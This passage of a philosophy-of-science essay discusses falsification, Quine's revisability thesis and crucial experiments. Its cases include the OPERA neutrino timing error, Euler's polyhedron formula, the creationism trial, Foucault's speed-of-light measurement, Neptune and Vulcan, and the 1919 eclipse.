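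Adam and colleagues also found that the master clock's oscillator ran slightly fast between synchronizations, which made some neutrinos look up to 74 nanoseconds late and hid part of the other error. Once they had corrected for both faults, the remaining difference was within the margin of error.

Two further measurements in 2012 did not reproduce the early arrival. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS*, used a separate detector on the same beam. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS*, used data that OPERA had collected specially for the measurement.

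In Popper's terms, the basic statements were records that the detector had stamped particular events with particular times, and nobody withdrew them. But the auxiliary hypothesis that the signal took 40,996 nanoseconds to reach the clock during the years of data-taking was false. Without it, the team could no longer infer from the time stamps that "neutrinos from this beam arrive about 60 nanoseconds before light would", which was the falsifying hypothesis. The team withdrew the falsifying hypothesis, so the theory that nothing travels faster than light was not refuted.

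The significance of six standard deviations took into account only the errors that the team had thought of, which did not include a loose cable, so it did not make the claim almost certainly true. Collecting more neutrinos would have reduced the statistical error and made the false result look even more impressive, because every neutrino's time depended on the same cable. An effect is reproducible in a useful sense only if people can find it with equipment that does not share the same faults.

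### Do decisions make science a matter of convention?

Popper largely accepted that if scientists decide which reports to accept, and which improbable results to count as excluded, they also decide which theories to keep. He wrote that "it is decisions which settle the fate of theories". But he saw a crucial difference between his view and conventionalism, in which scientists choose the laws themselves. On his view, scientists accept by agreement only singular statements, about what happened at a particular place and time, and whether a law survives depends on whether it is consistent with them.

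The OPERA case supports this reply. Most physicists surely expected relativity to survive, and a conventionalist could have declared any clock that contradicted it inaccurate by definition. The OPERA team instead found a fault in a cable and measured the delay before and after repairing it. Although they could decide whether to accept a reading, they had no control over its value. The delay could have been the same after the repair, and then the fault would not have explained the anomaly.

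It also matters little that observation reports depend on theories, as Popper insisted they always do. OPERA relied on satellite timing, which uses relativity, and the team added 2.2 nanoseconds to light's expected travel time to allow for the Earth's rotation. Relying on relativity did not guarantee a result in its favour, since the first result the team announced appeared to contradict it.

Popper's claim that experience never justifies a basic statement is harder to accept. Courts rely on jurors because they have heard the witnesses. If the jurors had followed every rule of procedure but heard none of the testimony, their verdict would be worthless. In the same way, it matters that the people who agree about a thread have looked at it. One can say that seeing the thread hold gives them a reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe that it held, without accepting Fries's immediate knowledge.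 This means giving up Popper's view that only statements can justify statements, but he needed that view to exclude certainty, and fallible reasons exclude it just as well.

Popper's account also leaves open how much checking is enough. He said that the rules are needed mainly for reports that contradict a well-tested theory. Examining those reports more closely is sensible, but a fault that makes a result agree with the accepted theory may then go unnoticed. OPERA's fast oscillator had been making neutrinos look late for years, and the team found it only because they were investigating why neutrinos seemed to arrive early.

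## Are only empirical claims open to revision?

The OPERA physicists kept relativity and gave up an assumption about an optical fibre. Quine held that scientists in that position could in principle give up anything they believe, including the logic and arithmetic in their calculations. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) he wrote that "no statement is immune to revision", and that any statement can be "held true come what may". If he was right, every claim is open to revision, so this openness can't be the mark of empirical claims.

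Quine attacked the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic statements, whose truth also depends on what the world is like. In the paper's last section, he argues roughly as follows.

1. A failed prediction does not show which of the assumptions behind it is false.
2. Scientists also use mathematics and logic to derive the prediction, so these belong to what the failure puts in question. What experience tests is the whole of science.
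3. People can therefore keep any statement by changing others. Someone who looks down Elm Street and sees no brick houses can go on saying that there are some, by pleading hallucination.
4. For the same reason, they can give up any statement. Some had proposed dropping the law of excluded middle, that either a statement or its negation is true, to simplify quantum mechanics. Quine saw no difference in principle between this and replacing Newton's physics with Einstein's.
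5. Philosophers took analytic statements to be the ones that hold whatever happens. If people can keep any statement, every statement qualifies, and if they can give up any statement, none does. Either way there is no boundary.

Quine allowed for differences of degree. A surprise on Elm Street would usually change our minds about the houses there, not about physics. But he thought this difference only reflects which statements we are more likely to revise in practice.

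Popper had already granted that people can hold on to any statement, as the conventionalists had shown, and he proposed his rules in response. The claim that people can give up any statement is a more serious problem for a criterion based on revision. Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, points out that this claim is not very interesting as psychology, since people can change their minds about anything for bad reasons, and that it matters only if the change could be rational.

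### Principles that only a rival theory can overthrow

The philosopher Hilary Putnam at first agreed with Quine, and tried to explain why some statements look immune to revision when they are not. Anyone can refute "the leaves always turn in October" by looking at trees. But before general relativity, most scientists could not imagine an observation that would make it rational to give up Euclid's geometry as a description of space. If a surveyor in 1750 had found that the angles of a huge triangle added up to 181 degrees, his colleagues would have blamed his instruments or said that something had bent the light.

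Physicists gave up Euclidean geometry only when Einstein offered a whole alternative, with a different geometry, a different physics and a new account of what measurements mean. Putnam (1978), in *There Is at Least One A Priori Truth*, calls a principle of this kind contextually a priori. A priori knowledge is justified independently of experience, and Putnam thought a principle can have something like this status as long as people know of no alternative.

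Tsou (2010), in *Putnam's Account of Apriority and Scientific Change*, discusses another of Putnam's examples. Before Einstein, physicists treated e = ½mv² as the definition of kinetic energy, and a physicist who got a wrong answer with it would look for the mistake elsewhere. In special relativity, the energy of a body of mass m moving at speed v is

mc²/√(1 − v²/c²) = mc² + ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …

A body at rest has the energy mc², so the other terms are the energy of its motion. The old definition gives only the first of these. At the Earth's orbital speed, the second is less than a hundred-millionth as large as the first, so experiments on ordinary moving bodies had understandably not exposed the error.

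Tsou reports that Putnam later called a statement empirical relative to a body of knowledge if people with that knowledge would know of possible observations that disconfirm it. This depends on what they know how to test, not on what they can imagine. The geometry example simplifies the history. Putnam admits that the mathematician Nikolai Lobachevsky treated the geometry of space as an empirical question long before Einstein.

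The philosopher Michael Friedman thinks that Quine's picture also hides how the parts of a theory depend on one another. Without the calculus and Newton's laws of motion, nobody could have stated his law of gravitation precisely, let alone tested it. The law describes a force, which physicists detect by the acceleration it causes, and acceleration is a rate of change, which they need the calculus to handle. Newton introduced all three to solve a single problem, so people may overlook this dependence and assume that observations tested all three together.

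Friedman (2002), in *Kant, Kuhn, And The Rationality Of Science*, discusses a distinction Hans Reichenbach drew in 1920 between two meanings of "a priori". The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant had called principles a priori both because they are fixed for all time and because they make knowledge of objects possible. Reichenbach thought relativity had disproved the first idea but not the second.

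Tsou argues that the principles that make testing possible are not necessarily the ones that scientists are most reluctant to change. The calculus was controversial when Newton used it, and Riemann's geometry was hardly an established part of physics when Einstein built general relativity on it. Conversely, scientists have great confidence in Avogadro's number, the 6.022 × 10²³ molecules in a mole of any substance, but it is an empirical value, and Jean Perrin could list thirteen independent ways of measuring it.

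This seems an improvement on Quine, who explained the special position of mathematics only by our reluctance to revise it. But Friedman agrees that the principles can change, and he points out that Carnap, whom Quine was attacking, had accepted in 1934 that even the rules of logic could change. So Friedman's view doesn't support using revisability alone to distinguish empirical claims from others.

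### Could anything be immune?

Putnam thought he had found a counterexample to Quine's claim in the principle that not every statement is both true and false. Before Einstein, nobody could have said what theory would replace Euclid's geometry. But we know exactly what theory we would have to accept if we gave up this principle. It would consist of every statement together with its negation, including both "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is not round."

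Putnam answered the objection that such a theory makes no real predictions by imagining a closed box with a sheet of paper in it, and a prediction that the paper is red on both sides and also not red. We can't picture this, but we can't picture a shade of red we have never seen either, and "the paper is a shade you have never seen" is still a good prediction. We dismiss the contradictory prediction because we know it can't come true.

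Putnam changed his mind about this twice before the paper appeared, and published both changes. In February 1977 he wrote that people can revise a statement either by denying it or by giving up one of its concepts. He thought they might give up the classical concepts of truth and falsity, as intuitionist mathematicians propose. In December he decided that this did not save Quine's claim that any statement can be revised. If giving up those concepts is the only way to give up the principle, then nobody can revise the statement "if we do not have to give up the classical notions of truth and falsity, then not every statement is both true and false". He added that it could never be rational to adopt a rule that lets us infer anything from anything.

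Putnam was surely right about that rule. We criticize a claim by showing that it conflicts with something else we accept, and someone who accepts every statement along with its negation has no reason to mind a conflict. But the exception is tiny, and it leaves geometry, arithmetic and most of logic open to revision, as Quine held. Putnam himself thought that in one way it was not very important.

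A common reply to Quine is that a priori knowledge need not be immune to revision. Philip Kitcher argued in 1983 that it must be, because no experience could undermine knowledge that is independent of experience. Since experience can undermine even mathematical beliefs, he concluded that they are not a priori knowledge. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem and then hears that a leading expert thinks it is false. She now has a reason to doubt her proof. On Kitcher's view, her earlier confidence must have rested partly on experience, since it depended on her not having heard such an objection.

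Casullo (2012), in *Articulating the A Priori–A Posteriori Distinction*, replies that this does not follow, because counterevidence can defeat a justification even if the absence of counterevidence was never part of it. The mathematician believed the theorem because of the proof, not because of the expert's silence. According to Casullo, Kitcher has since conceded this point. Kitcher then argued that philosophers traditionally expected a priori knowledge to set limits on what future experience could be like, which only unrevisable knowledge could do. Casullo answers that philosophers in the tradition of Descartes required all knowledge to be unrevisable, so the requirement was not specific to a priori knowledge. The philosopher Teixeira also argues that even if every belief is revisable, we have no good reason to conclude that none has an a priori justification.

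Casullo's view seems stronger to me, because what justifies a claim is a separate question from what could count against it. Kitcher's argument would also prove too much, since by the same reasoning a belief about the weather would rest partly on everything that might have led us to doubt it but didn't.

### Telling a change of belief from a change of meaning

H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied to Quine in 1956 that people can give up a sentence either by deciding that it is false or by changing what its words mean. If "bachelor" came to mean a sociable man, we would stop saying that all bachelors are unmarried, but we would not have discovered anything about bachelors. Quine could fairly ask how to tell the two cases apart, and Chalmers proposes a way.

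His method uses credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. A conditional credence, written cr(B|E), is someone's confidence in B supposing that E is true. Under the standard Bayesian rule, called conditionalization, a rational person who learns E and nothing else relevant should then be as confident in B as she previously was in B given E.

In Chalmers's example, Fred says that all bachelors are untidy. Then he meets a tidy, unmarried man of 25, and replies that the man is no bachelor, because bachelors must be over 30. Let B be Fred's sentence and E the evidence about the tidy man. To see how the test works, suppose that before the meeting Fred had a credence of 0.9 in B, 0.08 in E, and 0.002 in both together. Then

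cr(B|E) = cr(B and E)/cr(E) = 0.002/0.08 = 0.025.

So after meeting the man, Fred should have almost no confidence that all bachelors are untidy. If his credence is still 0.9, either he is being irrational or his word "bachelor" has changed its meaning. But if he would have said all along that a tidy 25-year-old makes no difference, his conditional credence was high from the start. In that case, he has not changed anything and was just using the word oddly.

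The same test applies to giving up a sentence. *Constructing the World, Chapter 7*, a handout in which Chalmers summarizes the argument, uses Putnam's example of "All cats are animals", which looks true by definition. Suppose we discovered that the furry creatures in our houses are robots controlled from Mars. If we would already say, before the discovery, that cats would not be animals in that case, the sentence was never true by definition. If we would say now that the sentence would still be true, but gave it up after discovering the robots, we would have changed the meaning of "cat" or made a mistake in reasoning.

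Chalmers concludes that nobody can rationally keep every sentence, whatever the evidence, without changing what some of them mean. He is more cautious about Quine's other claim, that every sentence is open to rejection. He admits in the handout that this is not so obviously false, but he sees no good grounds for believing it. *Quinean Updates* (2018) replies in Quine's defence that both of his theses, properly understood, are largely consistent with Bayesian principles.

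Chalmers lists the objection that people do not always have the conditional credences his test requires. Geometry shows that this is a serious problem. In 1750 nobody had any particular confidence in Euclid's axioms on the supposition of Einstein's evidence, because nobody had thought of the theory that made such evidence relevant. Chalmers can appeal to the credence an ideal reasoner would have had, but we can't discover that by asking anyone. The test therefore works worst on scientific revolutions, which were Quine's best examples.

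It works much better on Fred. He replies by changing a definition, which is a conventionalist stratagem. Anyone who suspects him of this can ask him in advance what he would say if a tidy young man turned up.

### Criticism without observation

Mathematicians also revise their claims, usually without observing anything. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64), Lakatos retold the history of one of Leonhard Euler's formulas as an argument between a teacher and his pupils. Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for any solid with flat faces, where V, E and F are the numbers of its corners, edges and faces. The teacher gives Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof, in which the first step is to imagine that the solid is hollow and made of rubber, remove one face and stretch the rest out flat. The pupils respond with counterexamples.

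| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Square picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

Some of the pupils deny that the new solids are polyhedra, and narrow the definition each time someone finds another counterexample. Lakatos called this monster-barring. It is much like saying that lead with the wrong melting point is not lead. He preferred to look for the step where the proof fails. Nobody can flatten a picture frame by removing one face and stretching the rest, so the improved theorem covers only solids that we can flatten this way. It applies to fewer solids than Euler's conjecture did, but it explains why the formula holds for them.

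Philosophical theories are harder to criticize, since often nobody can produce even a counterexample of this kind. In a 1958 paper, Popper pointed out that irrefutable theories can't all be true, because determinism and indeterminism are both irrefutable and contradict each other. He suggested treating a philosophical theory as an attempt to solve a problem, and asking whether it solves the problem, whether a rival solves it better, and whether it has only moved the difficulty elsewhere. One of his examples was the theory that the world is my dream. This removes the question of how the dreamer can know about things outside his mind, but leaves him to explain why his dream contains so much that he didn't expect.

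William Bartley, who had studied with Popper, extended this attitude to everything in *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962). Rationalists had often said that people should accept only what they can justify by argument. Their opponents answered that rationalists could not justify that principle, and so relied on faith like everybody else. Popper had more or less conceded this in 1945, when he wrote of a faith in reason. Bartley dropped the demand for justification. For him, a rationalist holds every position open to criticism, including rationalism itself, and does not need faith to do so. One can criticize a position by showing that it is inconsistent, that it conflicts with observation or established science, or that it fails to solve the problem it was meant to solve.

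John Post objected in 1972 that this proposal defeats itself. Let A be "every position is open to criticism" and let B be "A is open to criticism". Since B follows from A, an argument that B is false is also an argument against A. But an argument against A shows that A is open to criticism, and therefore that B is true. Nobody can successfully criticize B, so A is false. The argument is ingenious and may be correct, but the exception, as with Putnam's principle, is a very special statement and doesn't justify exempting ordinary beliefs.

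So Quine was right that far more than empirical science is open to revision, even if not quite everything is. Empirical claims are distinctive because observation can count against them. Arguments can count against them too, as they can against a theorem. But if someone counted the corners, edges and faces of an ordinary box and found that corners minus edges plus faces came to 3, instead of the 2 given by Euler's formula, nobody would doubt the formula, and they would count again.

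Quine would answer that observations can count even against logic, and would cite quantum mechanics. Putnam's relative notion of the empirical answers most of this objection. We already know which observations would count against "this thread will hold two pounds", but nobody could describe an observation that would count against the law of excluded middle without first supplying a new theory to go with it. On Putnam's notion, the line between empirical and other claims can move as people learn more, which Popper's purely logical definition does not suggest. For example, claims about the geometry of space were not empirical in 1750 but are now.

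### Creationism in court

In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), Laudan also objected that Popper's criterion is too broad, because it counts as scientific any crank claim that we can show to be false. Flat-Earthers and astrologers qualify if they can name an observation that would change their minds, even if somebody has already made that observation.

Laudan had recently written about a court case that raised this problem. In 1981 Arkansas passed a law requiring its public schools to give "balanced treatment" to evolution and what the law called creation science. In January 1982, in *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education*, Judge William Overton struck the law down as an unconstitutional attempt to advance religion. He also found that creation science was not science. The philosopher Michael Ruse had testified about what science is, and Overton listed five features of it: science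 follows natural law, it explains things by natural law, its claims are testable, they are falsifiable, and its conclusions are tentative.

Laudan had no sympathy for creationism, but he thought this reasoning was bad. Creationists said that the Earth is only thousands of years old and that a worldwide flood accounts for much of its geology. Geologists have tested these claims and found them false. Calling them unfalsifiable spares them the most damaging criticism, which is that they are false. (Overton's opinion was a little more careful than this suggests. The claim he called unfalsifiable was creation out of nothing, and he complained that creationists had worked out the Earth's age from Old Testament genealogies.) Laudan concluded that philosophers should stop asking whether a claim is scientific and ask instead how well the evidence supports it.

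He was right about single statements, and Popper would have had to agree, since a falsified theory is still falsifiable. But Popper did not think logical form was enough. A creationist who responds to every old rock by suggesting that radioactive decay used to be faster, or that God made the rock look old, is using conventionalist stratagems, however testable his original claim was. Overton made a similar point when he wrote that people can't call their method scientific if they "start with the conclusion and refuse to change it regardless of the evidence". Laudan answered that only the evidence for creationism matters, not the stubbornness of creationists.

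Massimo Pigliucci and Maarten Boudry defended the distinction in a collection they edited, *Philosophy of Pseudoscience* (2013). Laudan had asked for conditions that every science meets and nothing else does. Pigliucci replies that many useful concepts have no such conditions. Fields differ by degree in how much empirical knowledge they have and how well developed their theories are. Particle physics ranks high on both measures and astrology ranks low, even though some fields in between are hard to classify. Boudry adds that the border between science and fields such as history or philosophy mostly reflects how people divide up their work. He thinks it matters much more whether someone is investigating a question or only imitating an investigation, and we can often tell which without settling where science ends and history or philosophy begins.

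Sven Ove Hansson, in the same collection, calls a statement pseudoscientific if it concerns a subject within science in a broad sense, is so unreliable that nobody should trust it, and belongs to a doctrine whose leading supporters present it as the most reliable knowledge on its subject. The last condition separates pseudoscience from honest error. OPERA's report that neutrinos had arrived early was a mistake in physics, but the team said it would keep looking for the fault.

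Judging how people conduct an inquiry is slower than examining a sentence, and it invites accusations of bad faith. We also can't fairly expect creationists never to be stubborn, since respectable physicists sometimes are. More importantly, judging conduct does not tell us whether a claim is true, since a dogmatist may happen to be right, so we still have to answer Laudan's question about the evidence. But it does answer his objection, because a creationist who agreed in advance to accept the results of dating the rocks, and then accepted them, would have conducted a good inquiry even though the claim was false.

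## Can one experiment decide between two theories?

The English philosopher Francis Bacon thought that one experiment could sometimes decide between two theories. In *Novum Organum* (1620) he described observations that settle which of two explanations is right, and named them after the crosses that stood at forks in the road to direct travellers. One of his examples was whether heavy bodies fall because of their own nature or because the Earth attracts them. He proposed setting a weight-driven clock and a spring-driven clock to the same time, then taking the weight-driven one up a steeple. If the Earth attracts the weights, they should pull less strongly at the top, and that clock should run slower than the other.

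Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his 1906 book, that a "crucial experiment" of this kind is impossible in physics. His main example was an experiment that many physicists thought had settled what light is.

### Is light a body or a wave?

Newton, and later Pierre-Simon Laplace and Jean-Baptiste Biot, held that light consists of tiny projectiles. Christiaan Huygens, Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel held that it consists of waves in an ether. Both theories explained why a ray bends when it enters water. If i is the angle between the ray in air and a line perpendicular to the surface, and r is the corresponding angle in water, measurements give sin i / sin r ≈ 4/3.

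According to the projectile theory, the water attracts each projectile as it arrives. This speeds up its motion towards the surface but not its motion along the surface, so

v(air) × sin i = v(water) × sin r, and therefore v(water)/v(air) = 4/3.

According to the wave theory, each wave crest must stay unbroken where it crosses the surface, which requires

sin i / v(air) = sin r / v(water), and therefore v(water)/v(air) = 3/4.

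Light should travel a third faster in water than in air if it consists of projectiles, and a quarter slower if it consists of waves. François Arago suggested comparing the two speeds, and Léon Foucault did so in 1850. He reflected light from a spinning mirror, sent some of it through air and some through water, and returned it to the mirror. The mirror had turned slightly in the meantime, so slower light came back at a different angle. The light that had crossed only air made a colourless spot, and the light that had crossed water made a greenish one. The position of the greenish spot showed that light was slower in water.

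Arago thought this proved that light is a wave. Duhem gave two reasons why it did not.

The projectile theory had made its prediction only with the help of further assumptions, for example about how water acts on the projectiles. Foucault's result showed that the theory or at least one of these assumptions was false, but not which. Duhem thought physicists could certainly have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result, if they had considered it worth the trouble. Foucault had worded his own conclusion carefully. Morizot (2023), in *Historical synthesis supporting Duhem's demonstration of the impossibility of the 'experimentum crucis'*, quotes him as declaring the emission "system" incompatible with the facts, and a system is a group of hypotheses.

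Duhem also discussed an experiment by Otto Wiener, in which someone actually moved the blame. In polarized light the vibrations all lie in one direction across the ray, but physicists disagreed about which direction. Wiener showed that if Franz Neumann's answer was right, two overlapping beams should produce light and dark bands on a photographic film. No bands appeared. But Wiener had assumed that the brightness of light depends on the vibration's energy of motion, and Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's answer fits the result if brightness depends instead on the energy stored in the deformed medium. (Physicists now think that light has an electric and a magnetic vibration at right angles to each other, one in each of the disputed directions, and that the electric one affects the film.)

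Duhem's other reason was that refuting one theory does not establish its rival. Two contradictory statements in geometry cannot both be false, but "light consists of projectiles" and "light consists of waves in an ether" can be, and a physicist can never be sure of having listed every possibility. Duhem pointed out that James Clerk Maxwell had already described light as a periodic electrical disturbance. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light carries its energy in separate packets, now called photons, which behave in some ways like particles. Physicists have also given up the ether, so the theory favored in 1850 was false too, although light does travel more slowly in water.

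### How much does Popper's answer save?

Popper agreed that no experiment can establish a theory. He wrote in a note to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that Duhem had rejected crucial experiments because Duhem saw them as verifications, whereas Popper claimed only that they can falsify a theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that if one rival fails, that is a strong reason to accept the other, but for Popper "accept" can only mean keeping the theory and testing it further.

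This answers the point about theories nobody has listed, but a critic can still ask why the experiment refutes the theory rather than an assumption used with it. Popper replied in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) that a crucial test compares two whole systems that differ only in the theories in dispute. Suppose theory T₁ and the shared assumptions B imply that something will happen, T₂ and B imply that it won't, and it doesn't. Someone who wants to keep T₁ can blame B, but she then has to explain why her opponent's prediction, which also relied on B, came true.

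Foucault's experiment fits this description only in part. Both sides assumed that the mirror was turning steadily and that the tube contained water. But only the projectile theory included a law about how water attracts projectiles, and the experiment could not show whether that law or the hypothesis that light consists of projectiles was wrong, so Duhem's argument holds here. Popper more or less accepted this. He said that a test refutes a theory together with its background assumptions, and that scientists may later find that one of those assumptions was at fault.

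Cassini (2015) defends a weaker conception of crucial experiments, arguing that they can confirm one theory and disconfirm its rivals without giving sufficient reason to accept or reject any of them. He also points out that physicists can describe a result such as Foucault's in terms that both sides accept, so the result can still stand after the theories are abandoned.

Duhem thought good sense should limit what physicists believe when logic does not settle the matter. Biot had defended the projectile theory of light for years by adding corrections to it, and he gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem wrote that logic did not compel Biot to do so, but that holding out any longer would have shown a lack of good sense. That seems right about Biot, but appealing to good sense doesn't help much with a case that is still open. Bayesians try to do better by dividing the blame for a failed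 prediction among the assumptions behind it, according to how probable each one was beforehand.

Duhem claimed less than Quine did, though philosophers often speak of a single "Duhem-Quine thesis". He was writing about physics, and about other sciences so far as they use its instruments. He thought a physiologist who cuts a nerve root to see whether an animal loses movement but keeps sensation can report what happens without relying on the theory she is testing. A physicist cannot leave theory "outside the laboratory door", because he needs it to interpret any reading. Duhem also thought that a failed prediction puts only physical hypotheses in question, whereas Quine thought it could put logic and mathematics in question too.

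Duhem's argument also does not imply Quine's claim that people can keep any statement they like. If one of ten assumptions is false, there may still be no credible way to keep a particular one by replacing some of the other nine. Gillies nevertheless thinks the two men's views can be combined into a plausible thesis. But scientists have to find out whether they can rescue a particular assumption by trying it, as astronomers did twice in the nineteenth century.

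### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England supposed that an unknown planet was pulling it off course, and calculated where the planet must be. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin looked where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune within one degree of that position.

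In 1859 Le Verrier announced a problem with Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, moves slowly around the Sun, mainly because other planets pull on Mercury. But it moves slightly faster than those pulls can explain. Later astronomers put the difference at about 43 arcseconds a century. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree, and 43 arcseconds is about the width of a small coin seen from a hundred metres away.)

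Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time a planet or a group of small bodies between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing such a planet cross the Sun's face, and astronomers called it Vulcan. Le Verrier calculated when it would cross again, but it did not appear. Others reported sightings, but nobody could find the planet a second time, and searches during eclipses in the early twentieth century failed.

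In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing Newton's law instead. If gravity weakens with distance to the power 2 + δ, the perihelion moves forward by about πδ radians in each orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, so its unexplained advance of 43 arcseconds a century is about 0.104 arcseconds per orbit, which gives δ ≈ 0.00000016. But by 1903 Ernest Brown's work had shown that this value did not fit the Moon's motion.

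Einstein derived the missing motion from general relativity in November 1915. The theory adds

6πGM / (ac²(1 − e²)) radians per orbit,

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 a century, and Einstein had no constant that he could adjust to get the right answer. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, give the value that observations then required as 45 ± 5. As Gillies notes, the two anomalies had looked very similar, but astronomers resolved one by changing an auxiliary hypothesis and the other by changing the main theory.

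Nobody could have known in advance which rescue would succeed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Popper used Neptune as an example of a legitimate rescue, because the new hypothesis led to new predictions. The Vulcan hypothesis turned out to be false, but it was legitimate by the same standard. In 1859 the case for Vulcan was even stronger than the case for Neptune had been in 1845, since the method had worked so well for Neptune.

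Astronomers could know in advance which observations would count against Vulcan. The hypothesis would have become a conventionalist stratagem if its defenders had answered every failed search by making the planet smaller or darker. Some did move in this direction, proposing first swarms of small bodies and then dust. But their options were limited, because there still had to be enough matter to disturb Mercury's orbit. Astronomers never found Vulcan, but they kept Newton's theory despite the discrepancy for 56 years, until a rival theory explained it.

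### The eclipse of 1919

General relativity also predicted an effect that nobody had yet measured. Starlight passing at a distance R from the Sun's centre should bend by an angle of 4GM/(c²R), which is 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. If light falls as an ordinary body would under Newton's law, the angle is half as large, 0.87 arcseconds.

Einstein himself had predicted the smaller figure in 1911, before he finished his theory. Bad weather and the First World War then prevented several attempts to measure it. Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, remarks that this was perhaps fortunate, because Einstein later changed his prediction.

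Astronomers could photograph stars so close to the Sun only during a total eclipse. The eclipse of 29 May 1919 was especially favourable because the Sun stood among the bright stars of the Hyades cluster. *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920) describes two expeditions meant to distinguish between the two deflections and a third possibility, that gravity does not affect light. Charles Davidson and Andrew Crommelin took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil. Eddington and a clockmaker, Edwin Cottingham, took one to the island of Principe, off the west coast of Africa. The teams compared their eclipse photographs with others of the same stars taken at night, when the Sun was in another part of the sky.

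The shifts were around a hundredth of a millimetre on the photographic plates. A slight change in a telescope's magnification also moves the images of stars outwards, so the astronomers had to separate this from the bending of light. They could because bending shifts the images of stars near the Sun most, while a change in magnification shifts those far from the centre of the plate most. But this requires sharp images of a good number of stars.

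The table gives each telescope's results in arcseconds at the Sun's edge, with errors as standard deviations.

| Telescope | Plates used | Result in 1919 | Standard deviations from 0.87 | Standard deviations from 1.75 | Remeasured in 1979 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sobral, 4-inch | 7 | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Principe, astrograph | 2 | 1.61 ± 0.45 | 1.6 | 0.3 | Plates lost |
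| Sobral, astrograph | 16 | 0.93, or 1.52 if the scale had not changed | No error given | No error given | 1.55 ± 0.34 |

The astrographs, telescopes with a wide field of view, were supposed to be the main instruments, and the 4-inch telescope was a backup. Clouds spoiled most of the plates at Principe. At Sobral the sky was clear enough, but the astrograph went out of focus. The observers developed four of its plates that night, and a note from 3 a.m. ends, "It seems doubtful whether much can be got from these plates." In July, when they took the comparison photographs, the astrograph was in focus again, although nobody had adjusted it. They thought the Sun's heat had distorted the mirror that reflected light into it, but they could not tell whether this had changed the scale of the images or only blurred them.

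This made a large difference to the result. The measurements from the blurred plates gave, on average,

α + 0.24e = 0.0435,

where α represents the bending and e the change of scale, both in turns of the measuring instrument's screw. The plates themselves suggested that e was 0.082. Then α is about 0.024, which means 0.93 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, close to the Newtonian value. But if the scale had changed only through known effects of the atmosphere and the Earth's motion, e was 0.020, and the bending was 1.52 arcseconds, much closer to Einstein's value. Dyson and colleagues published both figures and gave these plates little weight.

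In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour accused Eddington of bias. He admired Einstein's theory, and as a pacifist he wanted to reconcile British and German scientists after the war. Earman and Glymour argued that the Sobral astrograph's plates were about as good as the ones from Principe, and that the astronomers had confirmed the theory only by throwing out evidence against it. Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch repeated the charge in a popular book, *The Golem* (1993).

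Kennefick, who had already argued in *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007) that bias played no sinister role, replies that Eddington's critics accused the wrong man, because Eddington analysed only the Principe plates. The Sobral plates went to Greenwich, where Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, was in charge. Dyson was sceptical about relativity and wrote in 1920 that the result "was contrary to my expectations". Kennefick adds that the Newtonian figure depends on assuming that the astrograph's magnification had changed, which would mean the instrument had not worked as intended.

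Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody found a statistical mistake in the accusation. Earman and Glymour gave the discarded plates an error of 0.48 arcseconds, about the same as the error for Principe. But 0.48 is only the scatter among the individual results, and the comparable scatter for Principe was 0.22. The scatter also leaves out any fault that affected all the plates together, which was the reason for distrusting them. (The loose cable in the OPERA experiment was a fault of this kind.) When Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody combined the results from all three telescopes, the answer was slightly above Einstein's value. Earman and Glymour had supposed it would fall between the two predictions. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody mention that Schindler, among others, still sides with the accusers.

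The note from 3 a.m. is the best evidence against bias, because the observers doubted those plates before anyone had measured a deflection on them. Still, the Greenwich team decided how much weight to give the plates only after seeing the results. Eddington also changed his method because he had so few stars. He had planned to work out the change of scale from the eclipse plates, but instead took it from photographs of another part of the sky. He admitted this in print and had a good reason, since the temperature at Principe had hardly varied. But a sceptic can fairly ask whether he would have been as satisfied with the new method if the result had favoured Newton.

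The 1979 remeasurement makes this matter less. Astronomers at the Royal Greenwich Observatory examined the surviving Sobral plates with a modern machine, and the blurred ones gave 1.55 arcseconds, almost exactly Dyson's alternative figure. Kennefick allows that this match could be a coincidence. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) mentions numerous earlier reanalyses, made between 1923 and 1956, that agreed with the original results to within ten percent.

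So the experiment decided between the figures it set out to compare, although nearly all the evidence comes from seven plates taken with the backup telescope. It did not establish general relativity. In 1973 astronomers from the University of Texas photographed another eclipse, partly to test Einstein's theory against a rival theory in which gravity has an additional component. Some versions of the rival theory predict a deflection only a few percent smaller than Einstein's. The 1919 plates could not have shown the difference, and nobody had thought of the rival theory then.

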